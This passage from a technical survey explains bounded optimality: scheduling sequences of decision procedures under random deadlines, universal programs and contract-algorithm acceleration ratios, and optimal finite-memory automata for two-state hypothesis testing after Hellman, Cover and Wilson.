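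If each second of running time reduces utility by a fixed amount *c*, the best program is the single procedure with the highest value of *q* − *ct*. The quick procedure is worth 0.4 − *c* and the slow one 0.8 − 6*c*, so the slow one is better when *c* is below 0.08. Running both is worth 0.8 − 7*c*, which is always less than running the slow one alone. Russell and Subramanian note that a constant rate of loss can only be an approximation, since utilities have a finite range and so an agent cannot lose utility forever. The approximation is reasonable for keeping a taxi waiting or consulting a lawyer.

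These two cases correspond to the limiting and charging approaches, which a later section compares. In both, the designer knows how the value of an answer depends on time, and one procedure is enough.

### A deadline at a random time

Now suppose the designer knows only the probability *P*(*t*) that the deadline arrives by time *t*. At the deadline, the agent receives a signal and must act at once. In the mail sorter, the signal is the arrival of the next letter.

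Let the sequence contain *m* procedures in order of increasing quality, and let *T*ᵢ = *t*₁ + … + *t*ᵢ be the time at which procedure *i* finishes. If the deadline falls between *T*ᵢ and *T*ᵢ₊₁, the agent acts on the recommendation of procedure *i* and expects to earn *q*ᵢ. The probability of this is *P*(*T*ᵢ₊₁) − *P*(*T*ᵢ). Adding up the cases gives

$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[P(T_{i+1})-P(T_i)\big]\,q_i$$

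where *P*(*T*ₘ₊₁) is set to 1, because the last procedure's answer stands however late the deadline comes. Collecting the terms differently, with *q*₀ = 0, gives an equivalent formula:

$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{m}(q_i-q_{i-1})\,\big[1-P(T_i)\big]$$

Each procedure contributes its improvement over the previous one, multiplied by the probability that it finishes in time.

If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds, the quick procedure alone finishes in time with probability 0.9 and is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The slow one alone is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the agent runs the quick one and then the slow one, they finish at 1 and 7 seconds and together are worth 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48. Compared with running the slow procedure alone, running the quick one first loses 0.08 by delaying the slow one by a second, but gains 0.24 by giving the agent a result to use between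 1 and 7 seconds.

Russell and Subramanian represent this with a performance profile, the quality of the answer the agent would give if interrupted at each moment. For the sequence of two, the profile is 0 for the first second, 0.4 for the next six and 0.8 for the last three. The area under it is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, and dividing by the ten seconds gives 0.48 again. If one sequence's profile is at least as high as another's at every moment, it is at least as good for any distribution of deadlines.

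The advantage of the sequence depends on the signal, and some deadlines come without one. An author who keeps polishing a paper, for example, gets no warning before a rival publishes the same result. Without a signal in the earlier example, an agent that ran both procedures would act at 7 seconds, with a 0.3 chance of being in time, and would earn 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on average. It would do better to run only the quick procedure and act as soon as it finishes, which would earn 0.36 on average. Russell and Subramanian do not analyze deadlines without a signal.

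### Finding the best sequence

A program that uses all of 40 procedures can run them in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders, but the designer can ignore most of these. A procedure that comes after a better one never changes the agent's action and only delays whatever follows, so the designer can drop it. There is also no reason to run a procedure before another that is both faster and better. The designer therefore needs to consider only sequences in which each procedure is better than the one before. With *n* procedures there are at most 2ⁿ of these, which is still about 1.1 trillion for 40 procedures.

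Dynamic programming avoids checking them one by one. This method solves a large problem by solving smaller ones first and storing the answers. Here the stored answer *S*(*i*, *t*) is the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure *i* at time *t*. The designer computes it from earlier entries:

$$S(i,t)=\max_{k<i}\Big[S(k,\,t-t_i)+(q_i-q_k)\big(1-P(t)\big)\Big]$$

When *k* = 0, no procedure came before, and *S*(0, *t*) and *q*₀ are both 0. The rule works because the gain from adding a procedure depends only on which procedure came last and when it finished, so the designer needs to keep only the best of the sequences that share both.

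Add to the example a medium procedure with quality 0.7 and a run time of 3 seconds. The table then has these entries:

| Last procedure | Finishes at | Sequence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 1 | quick | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| medium | 3 | medium | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| medium | 4 | quick, medium | 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| slow | 6 | slow | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| slow | 7 | quick, slow | 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 |
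| slow | 9 | medium, slow | 0.49 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.50 |
| slow | 10 | quick, medium, slow | 0.54 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54 |

The best value is 0.54. Adding the slow procedure at the end doesn't change this value, because the procedure cannot finish before the last possible deadline, so the designer can leave it out. In general, adding a better procedure to the end of a sequence never lowers the sequence's value, so the designer can find the best value among the entries for the highest-quality procedure.

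The running time is proportional to *n*²*L*, where *L* is the sum of the run times. With only three procedures the method saves nothing, because the table lists all seven sequences. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, …, 40 seconds, *L* is 820 and *n*²*L* is about 1.3 million, far below a trillion. The dependence on *L* is a weakness, because measuring the same run times in milliseconds makes the table a thousand times longer. Rounding the run times makes the method faster and keeps the result close to optimal. For some distributions, an exact method also avoids the dependence on *L*. One is the exponential distribution, under which a deadline that has not yet arrived is always equally likely to arrive in the next second. The time is then proportional to *n*². Russell and Subramanian did not settle whether the general problem is inherently hard.

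### The mail sorter

A mail-reading system of the time used a single neural network on a chip. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter to measure how much a sequence of networks would improve on a single one. They assumed that a network that runs for *t* seconds reads a zip code correctly with probability 1 − *e*^(−0.9*t*), so a one-second network is right about 59 percent of the time and a three-second network about 93 percent. Their candidates were 40 networks with evenly spaced run times from 1 to 40 seconds.

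A correctly sorted letter earned 1 and a misrouted one earned 0. The sorter could also reject a letter, for a utility at least as high as that of misrouting it. Rejection took no time, so every program could begin with it as a default, and the machine never jammed when the next letter arrived early. The overall score combined accuracy, the rejection rate and speed. They compared four programs:

- the best sequence of networks;
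- the best single network;
- the network whose run time equals the average gap between letters, so that it finishes about half the time;
- the network that finishes in 90 percent of cases.

The best sequence and the best single network both scored highest at about six letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7 percent better with no additional hardware. When letters arrived every 1 to 4 seconds, the sequence gained because a few short networks did better than one longer network. When the average gap was 7 seconds or more, it gained because it had usually finished running at least one short network before the next letter came, and so rejected fewer letters.

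Each of the two rules of thumb did well only for some average gaps. The network that finishes 90 percent of the time did poorly when the average gap was 3 seconds or less, but matched the best single network when it was above 4 seconds. The network that finishes half the time matched the best single network when the average gap was up to 2 seconds, but did far worse when it was above 5 seconds.

Another test varied how regular the arrivals were while keeping the average gap between them at 20 seconds. The performance of the sequence hardly changed, and its advantage over the single network grew as arrivals became less regular. This is because the agent is more likely to need a quick answer when the deadline is less predictable. With the quick and slow procedures from before, the slow procedure alone and the sequence of two are both worth 0.8 if the deadline always comes at 7 seconds. They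 are worth 0.53 and 0.60 respectively if it is uniform from 4 to 10 seconds, and 0.46 and 0.57 if it is uniform from 0 to 14 seconds.

The 7 percent gain comes from a simulation with an assumed accuracy curve, and would change with the curve. If accuracy rose more slowly with run time, for example, a short network would be a poorer fallback. The advantage under variable deadlines is more general, because an agent that runs a single procedure has only its default if the deadline arrives before the procedure finishes.

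### Learning the procedures

Russell and Subramanian also consider a designer who does not know the quality of the procedures in advance, but learns one procedure from examples for each possible run time and then estimates how good each one is. They make no assumption about the form of the correct decision rule. They require only that, with high probability, the quality of each learned procedure is within ε of the best possible for its run time, and that each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the true value. If the procedures are written in certain languages, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as these requirements become stricter.

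If the designer feeds the learned procedures and the estimates into the sequencing method, the resulting program *M* satisfies

$$V(M^{*},H)-V(M,H)\;\le\;\varepsilon+2\varepsilon_q$$

The first term covers the procedures, which may be slightly worse than the best ones. The second arises because the designer may choose the wrong sequence. Suppose one sequence is worth 0.52 and another 0.50, and the designer underestimates the first by 0.01 and overestimates the second by 0.01. Both then appear to be worth 0.51, and a designer who picks the second loses 0.02, twice the error in each estimate. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the total loss is at most 0.04.

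By the theorem, the probability of meeting this bound is above 1 − *m*(δ + δ_q), where *m* is the number of procedures in the best program, and δ and δ_q are the chances of failure for one procedure and one estimate. That seems slightly too generous, because the designer may choose a sequence that uses other procedures, and the proof needs accurate estimates for those as well. Counting the estimates for all *n* learned procedures is safer and gives 1 − *m*δ − *n*δ_q. With 5 procedures in the best program, 40 learned procedures, and both chances of failure at 0.001, this lower limit on the probability is 95.5 percent instead of 99 percent. The result still holds in substance, because the designer can make δ_q as small as they like by using more examples. The theorem also assumes that the designer already knows the run times and the distribution of deadlines.

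### Optimal on a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is a demanding standard. A tiny change to the machine can change which program is best, and for programs more complicated than these sequences, proving that one is the best may be very hard. Computer scientists face a similar problem when they compare ordinary algorithms, and they usually handle it by ignoring constant factors. They care whether the running time of a sorting program grows like *n* log *n* or like *n*², but not whether the program could be made 10 percent faster.

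Russell and Subramanian relax their own standard in the same way. Let *kH* be the machine *H* made *k* times faster, and let *V*\*(*M*, *H*, *n*) be the lowest value that *M* obtains on *H* in any environment of complexity *n*. A program *M* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that

$$V^{*}(M,kH,n)\;\ge\;V^{*}(M',H,n)\quad\text{for every program } M' \text{ and every } n>n_0$$

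In other words, once the environment is complex enough, *M* on a machine faster by some fixed factor would do at least as well in the worst case as any program on the original machine. Another version gives *kH* *k* times the memory instead of *k* times the speed, and a third uses expected values instead of the worst case.

For example, suppose the fastest possible sorting program takes *n* log₂ *n* steps to sort *n* items. A program that takes three times as many steps meets the standard with *k* = 3. A program that takes *n*² steps would need a machine about 100 times faster to match the fastest one on a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster on a million, so no fixed *k* is enough. Russell and Subramanian prove that for ordinary problems like this, where only a correct answer has value and sooner is better, a program meets their standard exactly when it is optimal in the usual sense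 of complexity theory.

Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because many of their programs control when they stop, and such a program might use its time differently if it had longer. The definition puts no upper limit on *k*, so a program can meet it and still be useless in practice. They accept this and say they would be content with a program that met the definition unless *k* were enormous.

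### One program for every deadline

A single program can meet the weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, under all three kinds of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian call a program universal if it meets this standard for every value function in a family. These functions must rank actions in the same order but may differ in how time affects utility. For example, one may have a deadline at 5 seconds, another may reduce utility with each second, and a third may have a random deadline.

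A designer can build one by finding the best program for each of the known deadlines τ, 2τ, 4τ, 8τ and so on, then running these programs in order. The time τ must be shorter than any procedure's run time. With the quick and slow procedures and τ = 0.5 seconds, the first five deadlines are 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. No procedure fits in half a second, so the first program does nothing. The next three run the quick procedure and the fifth runs the slow one. The quick answer is ready after 1 second and the slow one after 1 + 1 + 1 + 6 = 9 seconds.

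On the original machine, with the deadline uniform from 0 to 10 seconds, this program is worth 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.40, compared with 0.48 for the sequence designed for that distribution. On a machine four times as fast, the answers are ready after 0.25 and 2.25 seconds. No program on the original machine can produce these answers before 1 and 6 seconds, so the universal program on the faster machine does at least as well as any program on the original one, whatever the deadline.

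A machine four times as fast is always enough if the component programs are exactly optimal for their deadlines. Suppose the deadline *d* falls between 2ʲτ and 2ʲ⁺¹τ. The component designed for 2ʲ⁺¹τ is at least as good as any program that must finish by *d*. It and all the components before it take less than 2ʲ⁺²τ in total, which is at most 4*d*, so a machine four times as fast finishes them by *d*. In the example, a machine 1.5 times as fast would have been enough. If the components are optimal only on a machine three times as fast, the two factors multiply, and the universal program may need a machine twelve times as fast.

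The universal program can stop when a signal arrives at the deadline. If there is instead a penalty for each second of running time, no signal arrives, so the program needs another rule for stopping or its losses will keep growing. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, as in Simon's satisficing. This level is the quality that the best program for that penalty would reach, and the universal program stops as soon as it has an answer at least that good. At a penalty of 0.05 per second the level is 0.8, so the program on the faster machine stops after 2.25 seconds. Someone has to work out the level for each penalty before the program can be used this way.

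In the simulated mail sorter, the universal program ran on a machine four times as fast as the one running the optimal sequence, and it had higher throughput and accuracy for every arrival distribution tested. This agrees with the theorem, but the programs ran on different machines. A designer who already has the faster machine and knows the arrival distribution should still build the optimal sequence for it.

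### Why the factor is four

The doubling method comes from earlier work by Russell and Zilberstein on contract algorithms. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance, and it may return nothing useful if interrupted sooner. Such algorithms are often easier to write than ones that can stop at any moment. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) describes how to make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it for 1 second, then starting again with 2, then 4, then 8, and returning the result of the longest completed run on interruption.

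The acceleration ratio measures the efficiency lost in the conversion. It is the largest possible ratio of the time elapsed to the length of the longest completed run. According to *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020), running the converted system on a processor faster by this ratio makes it as efficient as a contract algorithm given the interruption time in advance.

A short calculation shows why doubling is a good choice. Suppose each run is *b* times as long as the last. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes, when the agent has spent time on it but cannot use the result. If the last completed run had length *L*, the unfinished one has length *bL*, and the total time spent is about *b*²*L*/(*b* − 1). The ratio of total time to *L* is therefore *b*²/(*b* − 1), which is 4.5 when *b* is 1.5, 4 when *b* is 2, and 4.5 again when *b* is 3. The ratio is higher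 when runs grow more slowly, because the agent repeats more work, and when they grow faster, because a late interruption wastes a longer run. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (1999) that no sequence gets below 4 on a single processor. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), only doubling sequences reach 4 under mild assumptions.

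More processors reduce the ratio. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with *m* processors the lowest possible ratio is

$$\frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m}$$

This is about 2.6 for two processors, 2.1 for three and 1.4 for ten, and it approaches 1 as *m* grows. But the total computing power rises. Two processors that are each 2.6 times as fast together provide 5.2 times the original speed, compared with 4 for a single processor.

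A prediction of the interruption time also helps, even if the agent does not fully trust it. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier result for this case. If the prediction is 10 seconds, the agent could run the algorithm once for 10 seconds, but an interruption at 9 seconds would leave it with nothing. It can instead shift the doubling sequence so that the runs of 1.25, 2.5 and 5 seconds, and the shorter ones before them, finish at exactly 10 seconds. The ratio is then 2 if the prediction is right and never worse than 4 if it is wrong. No schedule that keeps the guarantee of 4 can do better than 2 when the prediction is right.

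This benefit is lost if the interruption comes even a moment before 10 seconds, because the longest completed run is then 2.5 seconds and the ratio is back to almost 4. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore study an agent that has a probability distribution for the interruption time. They show that the agent can bring the ratio of the average interruption time to the average length of the longest completed run arbitrarily close to 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, while keeping the guarantee of 4. For some distributions, no schedule with that guarantee does better. For a worst-case distribution of this kind, small errors in the prediction make performance only slightly worse. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) extends the single-prediction approach to an agent that receives improved predictions while it is running and can adjust its remaining runs whenever a run finishes.

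## Limited memory in a world that stays the same

An agent with all the time it needs may still lack the memory to keep track of the thousands of pieces of evidence it receives before it has to act. In the simplest version of this problem, the world never changes and the agent makes a single decision at the end. Halpern and colleagues credit the economist Andrea Wilson with the first use of limited automata in decision theory. Two engineers, Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover, had already solved the core statistical problem in 1970.

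### The problem

The world is in one of two states, H or L, which are equally likely at the start. Before each signal, the process ends with probability η. If it ends, the agent must name the state, and it earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the process continues, the agent receives a high or a low signal, which points to the true state with probability ρ, the signal accuracy. When η is 0.01, the agent receives 99 signals on average.

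The agent's program is a finite automaton with *N* memory states. Each state has an answer, H or L, and the moves between states may be random. Since the payoff is 1 or 0, a program's expected payoff is its probability of being right. *Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) studied the long-run error rate of such programs when the signals never stop. *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2003) added the random ending and studied what happens as η goes to zero.

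The rule for moving between memory states has to be the same at every step. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, a survey by Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), explains that a time-varying rule gives the agent a clock that isn't counted as memory, even though a clock that runs forever is itself an unlimited memory. With such a clock, three memory states are enough to make the error as small as the designer likes.

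### Why a Bayesian needs unlimited memory

A Bayesian agent needs only one number from the past, the tally *d* of high signals minus low signals. The odds of H against L are

$$\left(\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)^{d}$$

so with ρ = 0.6 each high signal multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each low signal divides them by 1.5. The best answer is H when *d* is positive and L when it is negative.

The tally has no upper limit, and the agent cannot safely merge large values. Suppose it used the same memory state for tallies of 5 and 7. If six low signals followed, the tallies would be −1 and 1 and the right answers would differ, but the agent would give the same answer (or the same random mixture of answers) in both cases. The same argument applies to any two tallies that differ by 2 or more, so a perfect Bayesian needs infinitely many memory states. Hu (2022), in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers*,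 proves this for every η strictly between 0 and 1, except when one of the two signals rules out one of the states of the world, in which case a finite automaton can match the Bayesian.

Stopping the count early uses memory inefficiently. A majority vote over 23 signals is right about 84 percent of the time when ρ = 0.6. To take the vote, an automaton must count high and low signals separately until one count reaches 12, which takes 12 × 12 + 2 = 146 memory states. Because the number of states grows with the square of the number of signals, the error shrinks much more slowly than it could as memory increases, as Berg and colleagues note. An automaton with five memory states can be almost as accurate if the agent can wait for more signals.

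### The optimal automaton

Wilson shows that when η is close to zero, the memory states of the best automaton form a line. The agent starts in the middle, moves up one state after a high signal and moves down one after a low signal. At either end of the line it mostly stays where it is, even when a signal points the other way. For *N* = 5 and ρ = 0.6 the automaton looks like this:

| Memory state | After a high signal | After a low signal | Answer | Probability of H |
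|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | usually stay, rarely go to 2 | stay | L | 0.165 |
| 2 | go to 3 | go to 1 | L | 0.308 |
| 3 (start) | go to 4 | go to 2 | either | 0.500 |
| 4 | go to 5 | go to 3 | H | 0.692 |
| 5 | stay | usually stay, rarely go to 4 | H | 0.835 |

The last column gives the limit, as η goes to zero, of the probability that the world is in H, given that the process has ended with the agent in that memory state. In state *i*, this is the probability a Bayesian would assign to H after seeing *i* − 1 high signals and *N* − *i* low ones. Wilson interprets this as a memory that holds four facts at a time, where a new high signal replaces an old low one.

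These probabilities arise because, over a long run, the agent must step up from state 3 to state 4 as often as it steps down from 4 to 3. In H it steps up after 60 percent of the signals it receives in state 3 and steps down after 40 percent of those it receives in state 4, so it must spend 1.5 times as long in 4 as in 3. In L it spends 1.5 times as long in 3 as in 4. Each step up the line therefore multiplies the odds of H by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

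### How often to leave the end states

Let *x* be the exit probability, the chance that the agent leaves an end state when it receives a signal against that state. With the obvious choice, *x* = 1, the automaton is a tally with a maximum and a minimum, and the agent spends much of its time in the middle of the line, where its information is worst. With five memory states and ρ = 0.6, this agent is right 72.5 percent of the time in the long run.

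If *x* = 0, the agent soon reaches an end state and never leaves, so it almost never has to answer from the middle. But the end states are less informative. The agent reaches state 5 the first time its tally is 2, when the odds of H are only 1.5² = 2.25, and it ignores all later evidence. It is right 69.2 percent of the time.

A small positive *x* avoids both problems. An agent in state 5 receives contrary signals 60 percent of the time if the world is in L, but only 40 percent of the time if it is in H. It therefore leaves state 5 sooner when state 5 is wrong, so its still being there is evidence for H. This holds however small *x* is, as long as the process lasts long enough for the agent to leave and return many times. Reducing *x* at both ends makes the agent stay longer in each end state, but does not change how it divides its time between them. With endless signals, the agent is right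 81.4 percent of the time when *x* is 0.1 and 83.3 percent when *x* is 0.01. The figure approaches 83.5 percent as *x* approaches zero, but drops to 69.2 percent when *x* is exactly zero.

This jump is why, as Hellman and Cover found, no optimal automaton exists in general for an endless run of signals. For any positive exit probability, a smaller one does better, but zero does worse. With Wilson's random ending, a best automaton exists for any positive η, because an agent that might have to answer tomorrow cannot wait indefinitely for a chance to leave. The draft shows only that the exit probability goes to zero more slowly than η. In the *Supplement to "Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing"* (2014), which accompanies the published version, Wilson shows that *x*² divided by η approaches a constant. For five memory states and equally strong signals, the constant is 2, so *x*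 is approximately √(2η).

The table below compares the three policies for five memory states and ρ = 0.6. Its fifth column uses the best exit probability for each η.

| η | Average number of signals | Never leave | Always leave | Best exit probability | Unlimited Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.647 | 0.660 | 0.667 (*x* = 0.38) | 0.691 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.687 | 0.717 | 0.772 (*x* = 0.13) | 0.907 |
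| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 0.692 | 0.725 | 0.828 (*x* = 0.014) | 0.999 |
| toward 0 | no limit | 0.692 | 0.725 | 0.835 (*x* toward 0) | 1 |

With nine signals, the choice of policy hardly matters, and limited memory lowers the agent's accuracy by only about two percentage points. With ten thousand, the best exit probability raises accuracy by more than ten points compared with either extreme. The agent is then in an end state most of the time. Over the ten thousand signals it moves from the correct end state to the wrong one and back about six times, but someone who watched it for only a hundred might conclude that it ignores evidence.

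### The limiting payoff

In H, the agent spends (ρ/(1 − ρ))^(*N* − 1) times as long in the top state as in the bottom one. As η goes to zero it is almost always in one of the two, so its probability of being right approaches

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\right)^{N-1}}$$

For ρ = 0.6 and *N* = 5 this is 1/(1 + (2/3)⁴) = 0.835. If the agent never leaves the end states, the exponent is (*N* − 1)/2, because it starts halfway along the line and stops at the first end it reaches. The payoff is then 1/(1 + (2/3)²) = 0.692.

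An agent that never leaves would need nine memory states to match the payoff of 0.835 that an agent with rare exits gets from five. To be right 99 percent of the time, it would need 25 states, while the agent with rare exits would need 13. Unless the signals are perfect, neither agent can ever be certain, however many signals it receives, because the payoff stays below 1 for any finite number of memory states *N*.

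Hellman and Cover had already proved that no automaton can beat this. Their formula also covers unequal starting probabilities, π₀ and π₁. The lowest error rate that *N* memory states can approach is

$$P^{*}=\frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1\gamma^{N-1}}-1}{\gamma^{N-1}-1}$$

where γ is the highest likelihood ratio of any signal divided by the lowest. (The likelihood ratio of a signal is its probability in H divided by its probability in L.) For a two-valued signal with accuracy ρ, the two ratios are ρ/(1 − ρ) and its inverse, so γ is (ρ/(1 − ρ))². With equal starting probabilities, *P*\* then simplifies to one minus Wilson's payoff. The formula in the 2003 draft therefore agrees exactly with a result that Hellman and Cover had reached by a different route.

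The formula for *P*\* applies only if γ^(*N* − 1) is at least the starting odds for the more likely state. Suppose H has a starting probability of 0.7 and ρ is 0.6. The starting odds are 2.33, but with two memory states γ^(*N* − 1) is only 2.25, so the agent can do no better than to ignore the signals and always answer H, which is right 70 percent of the time. A third memory state raises this to 74 percent.

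### Why weaker signals go unused

Some signals are more informative than others. Suppose the agent can receive four, with these probabilities:

| Signal | In H | In L | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong for H | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 |
| weak for H | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| weak for L | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| strong for L | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A Bayesian would use all four signals. Wilson shows that for small enough η, the best automaton changes state only after the two strong signals, even though the agent receives them less than a fifth of the time.

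The reason is again the balance between neighboring memory states. If only the strong signal for H causes a move up, that move is nine times as likely in H as in L. A move down is four times as likely in L as in H, so each step up the line multiplies the odds of H by 36. If the agent also moved up after the weak signal for H, it would move up with probability 0.59 in H and 0.41 in L, a ratio of only 1.44, and each step would multiply the odds by about 5.8. With three memory states and exit probabilities set to balance the two kinds of error, the agent is right 97 percent of the time if it ignores the weak signal for H and 85 percent if it moves up on it. The agent does better because it uses its few available moves on the best evidence. This takes longer, but the delay matters little when η is close to zero.

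### From the draft to the published version

The published paper, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson 2014), keeps this picture but covers more cases. According to Hu's summary, the best automaton for small η still responds only to the strongest signal in each direction and moves only between neighboring memory states. According to the supplement, some middle states can also be "sticky" when the two strongest signals are not mirror images of each other, so the agent moves only some of the time after a relevant signal. This qualifies the draft, in which the agent always leaves a middle state after such a signal.

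The draft also states that the payoff increases with the number of memory states. The supplement proves that each extra state strictly raises the payoff, but only under a condition on the signals and η. This condition holds whenever η is small enough, and always for two equally strong signals. When the condition fails, extra memory can be useless. In Wilson's example with three memory states, the best automaton never leaves the top state, and one of the other two is either unused or a duplicate.

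### What randomness is worth

The rare exits need a source of chance, such as a coin, and having one can matter a lot. Suppose one signal in a million is low in H and one in a hundred is low in L. An agent with two memory states can move to "L" after any low signal and move back to "H" with probability 1 in 10,000 after each high signal. It is then in the wrong memory state about 1 percent of the time in both H and L, because in H a low signal is about 100 times less likely than a move back from "L", and in L it is about 100 times more likely.

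Without randomness, the agent would have to time that long wait by counting high signals, which takes far more than ten or twenty memory states. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proves that for any number of memory states, there are problems on which every deterministic automaton of that size does hardly better than guessing, while a randomized one with two states is almost always right.

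Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, shows that for any single fixed problem, a deterministic automaton can do better than the best random one if it has a fixed number of extra bits of memory. That number depends on the problem but not on the size of the memory. If it is 3, the deterministic automaton needs at most eight times as many memory states, since each bit doubles the number of states.

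The multiple can be large. In *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020) put a limit on how quickly a deterministic automaton's error can fall as its memory grows. If a high signal has probability 0.9999 in H and 0.25 in L, their formula implies that each extra memory state eventually divides the error by at most about 3.3 on average, whereas with randomness it divides the error by about 173. A random automaton can make a move as unlikely as the designer wants, but a deterministic one can make a move unlikely only by having it depend on an unlikely signal or a run of them. For signals with ρ = 0.6, their limit is higher than the rate that even a random automaton achieves, so it doesn't show how much randomness helps in that case.

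A real machine also needs resources to obtain randomness. An agent can extract random bits from the signals, but Berg and colleagues note that storing them uses memory.

### Imperfect recall

An agent that runs Wilson's automaton knows which memory state it is in and nothing else about the past. It does not know how many signals it has received or whether it has been in the same state before. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, and it can make an agent want to abandon its best plan.

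Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the standard example in 1997. A driver gets a payoff of 4 for taking the second exit on a highway, which leads home, 0 for taking the first exit, and 1 for driving past both. The exits look the same, and he will not remember whether he has already passed one. If he must either always turn off or always drive on, he should plan to drive on, since always turning off means taking the first exit. But when he reaches an exit, he may reason that it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off then seems to be worth 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by driving on, so he wants to change his plan.

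Wilson proves that this does not happen to her agent. In every memory state and after every signal, the move in the best plan is also the best move given what the agent believes there, as long as it expects to follow the plan everywhere else. For instance, a low signal in state 5 reduces the odds of H from about 5.1 to about 3.4. At those odds the agent is indifferent between staying and moving down, as it must be if it is willing to choose at random. The published version uses this property by treating the agent as a team, with a new player in charge of each memory state in each period, and describing the best plan as an equilibrium of their game.

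The result depends on two assumptions. First, the chance of ending must be the same at every step. If the process had a known last period, the agent might infer from its memory state how much time was left, and might then want to depart from the plan. Second, the agent must care only about whether its answer is right, not when it gives it. If it discounted later payoffs, it would give early periods more weight in judging its plan than in forming its beliefs, so the action the plan prescribes might not be the best one given those beliefs.

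The theorem removes a conflict between the agent now and the agent later, but it doesn't explain how the agent finds the plan.

### When a finite automaton can match the Bayesian

In Wilson's problem the agent has no control over when the process ends, so the tally can grow without limit. Chatterjee and Hu (2021), in *Learning with Limited Memory*, let the agent decide when to stop. Each further signal delays the payoff and makes it worth less. Their problem is a version of one that the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s. A Bayesian stops and answers as soon as the probability of H is high enough or low enough, so it never has to remember tallies beyond those points.

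Suppose the agent should stop when the probability of either state reaches 90 percent. With ρ = 0.6, this happens when the tally reaches 6 or −6. To do exactly what the Bayesian would do, the agent needs only 11 memory states for the tallies from −5 to 5, plus two for its final answers.

This works because a high and a low signal cancel exactly. It also works if one high signal cancels two low ones, as when their likelihood ratios are 4 and 1/2. But if the ratios are 3 and 1/2, no number of high signals exactly cancels any number of low ones, because no power of 3 is a power of 2. The agent might then hold any of infinitely many beliefs before it stops. Chatterjee and Hu show that a finite automaton can match the Bayesian if the logarithms of the likelihood ratios are in rational proportion, or if one signal completely reveals the state, but in almost all other cases it cannot.

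Outside these cases, the best finite automaton may behave as if one of them applied. If the high signal is very slightly stronger than the low one, the best automaton treats them as equally strong and uses no randomness. Chatterjee and Hu find that this can remain optimal even when the agent has spare memory states.

Randomness can again substitute for missing memory states when one signal is fully revealing. Suppose a low signal never occurs in H and occurs 20 percent of the time in L. An agent with a single memory state for waiting can answer L as soon as it receives a low signal and answer H with probability 0.01 after each high one. In L, it is wrong about 4 percent of the time. In H, it is always right, but it waits for 100 signals on average. If the penalty for delay is small enough, this agent does better than a deterministic one with several more memory states.

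### When the process may end soon

Wilson's description of the best automaton holds when η is close to zero. There is no general solution for larger values, but Hu found one for the case where a low signal fully reveals L. Suppose the low signal again occurs 20 percent of the time in L, and H has a starting probability of 0.2. Each high signal multiplies the odds of H by 1.25, so the agent should answer H only after seven high signals and no low one. For every η, nine memory states are enough to match the Bayesian: seven for the count, one for "H" and one for "L". With fewer states, the best automaton either moves up only some of the time after a high signal, so that it takes longer to cross a short line of states, or always answers L if H was unlikely enough to begin with.

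Hu then makes the low signal nearly revealing instead of fully revealing. With at least three memory states and a starting probability of H that is not too low, the best automaton goes straight from any state to the lowest one after a single low signal, and stays there. Hu calls this information stubbornness: no later run of high signals can change the automaton's answer, although a long enough run would persuade a Bayesian.

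This seems to contradict Wilson, whose agent moves one state at a time and always has some chance of leaving an end state, but the two analyses hold different things fixed. Wilson fixes the signals and lets η shrink, so the agent eventually has time to correct even very rare errors. Hu fixes η and strengthens the low signal until errors are so rare that the process will probably end before correcting them is worthwhile. An agent that expects a thousand signals should therefore keep a way out of its end states if low signals are often misleading, but not if they almost never are.

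Hu also tests whether the agent ignores weak evidence only in the limit. When he adds a third, sufficiently weak signal to the fully revealing case, the best automaton ignores it for every η. If he instead adds a signal about as strong as the existing high one, the agent may respond to both, even when η is very small. Wilson's sharper claim, that only the strongest signal in each direction matters, therefore depends on her assumption that no signal rules out either state.

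## Limited memory in a world that changes

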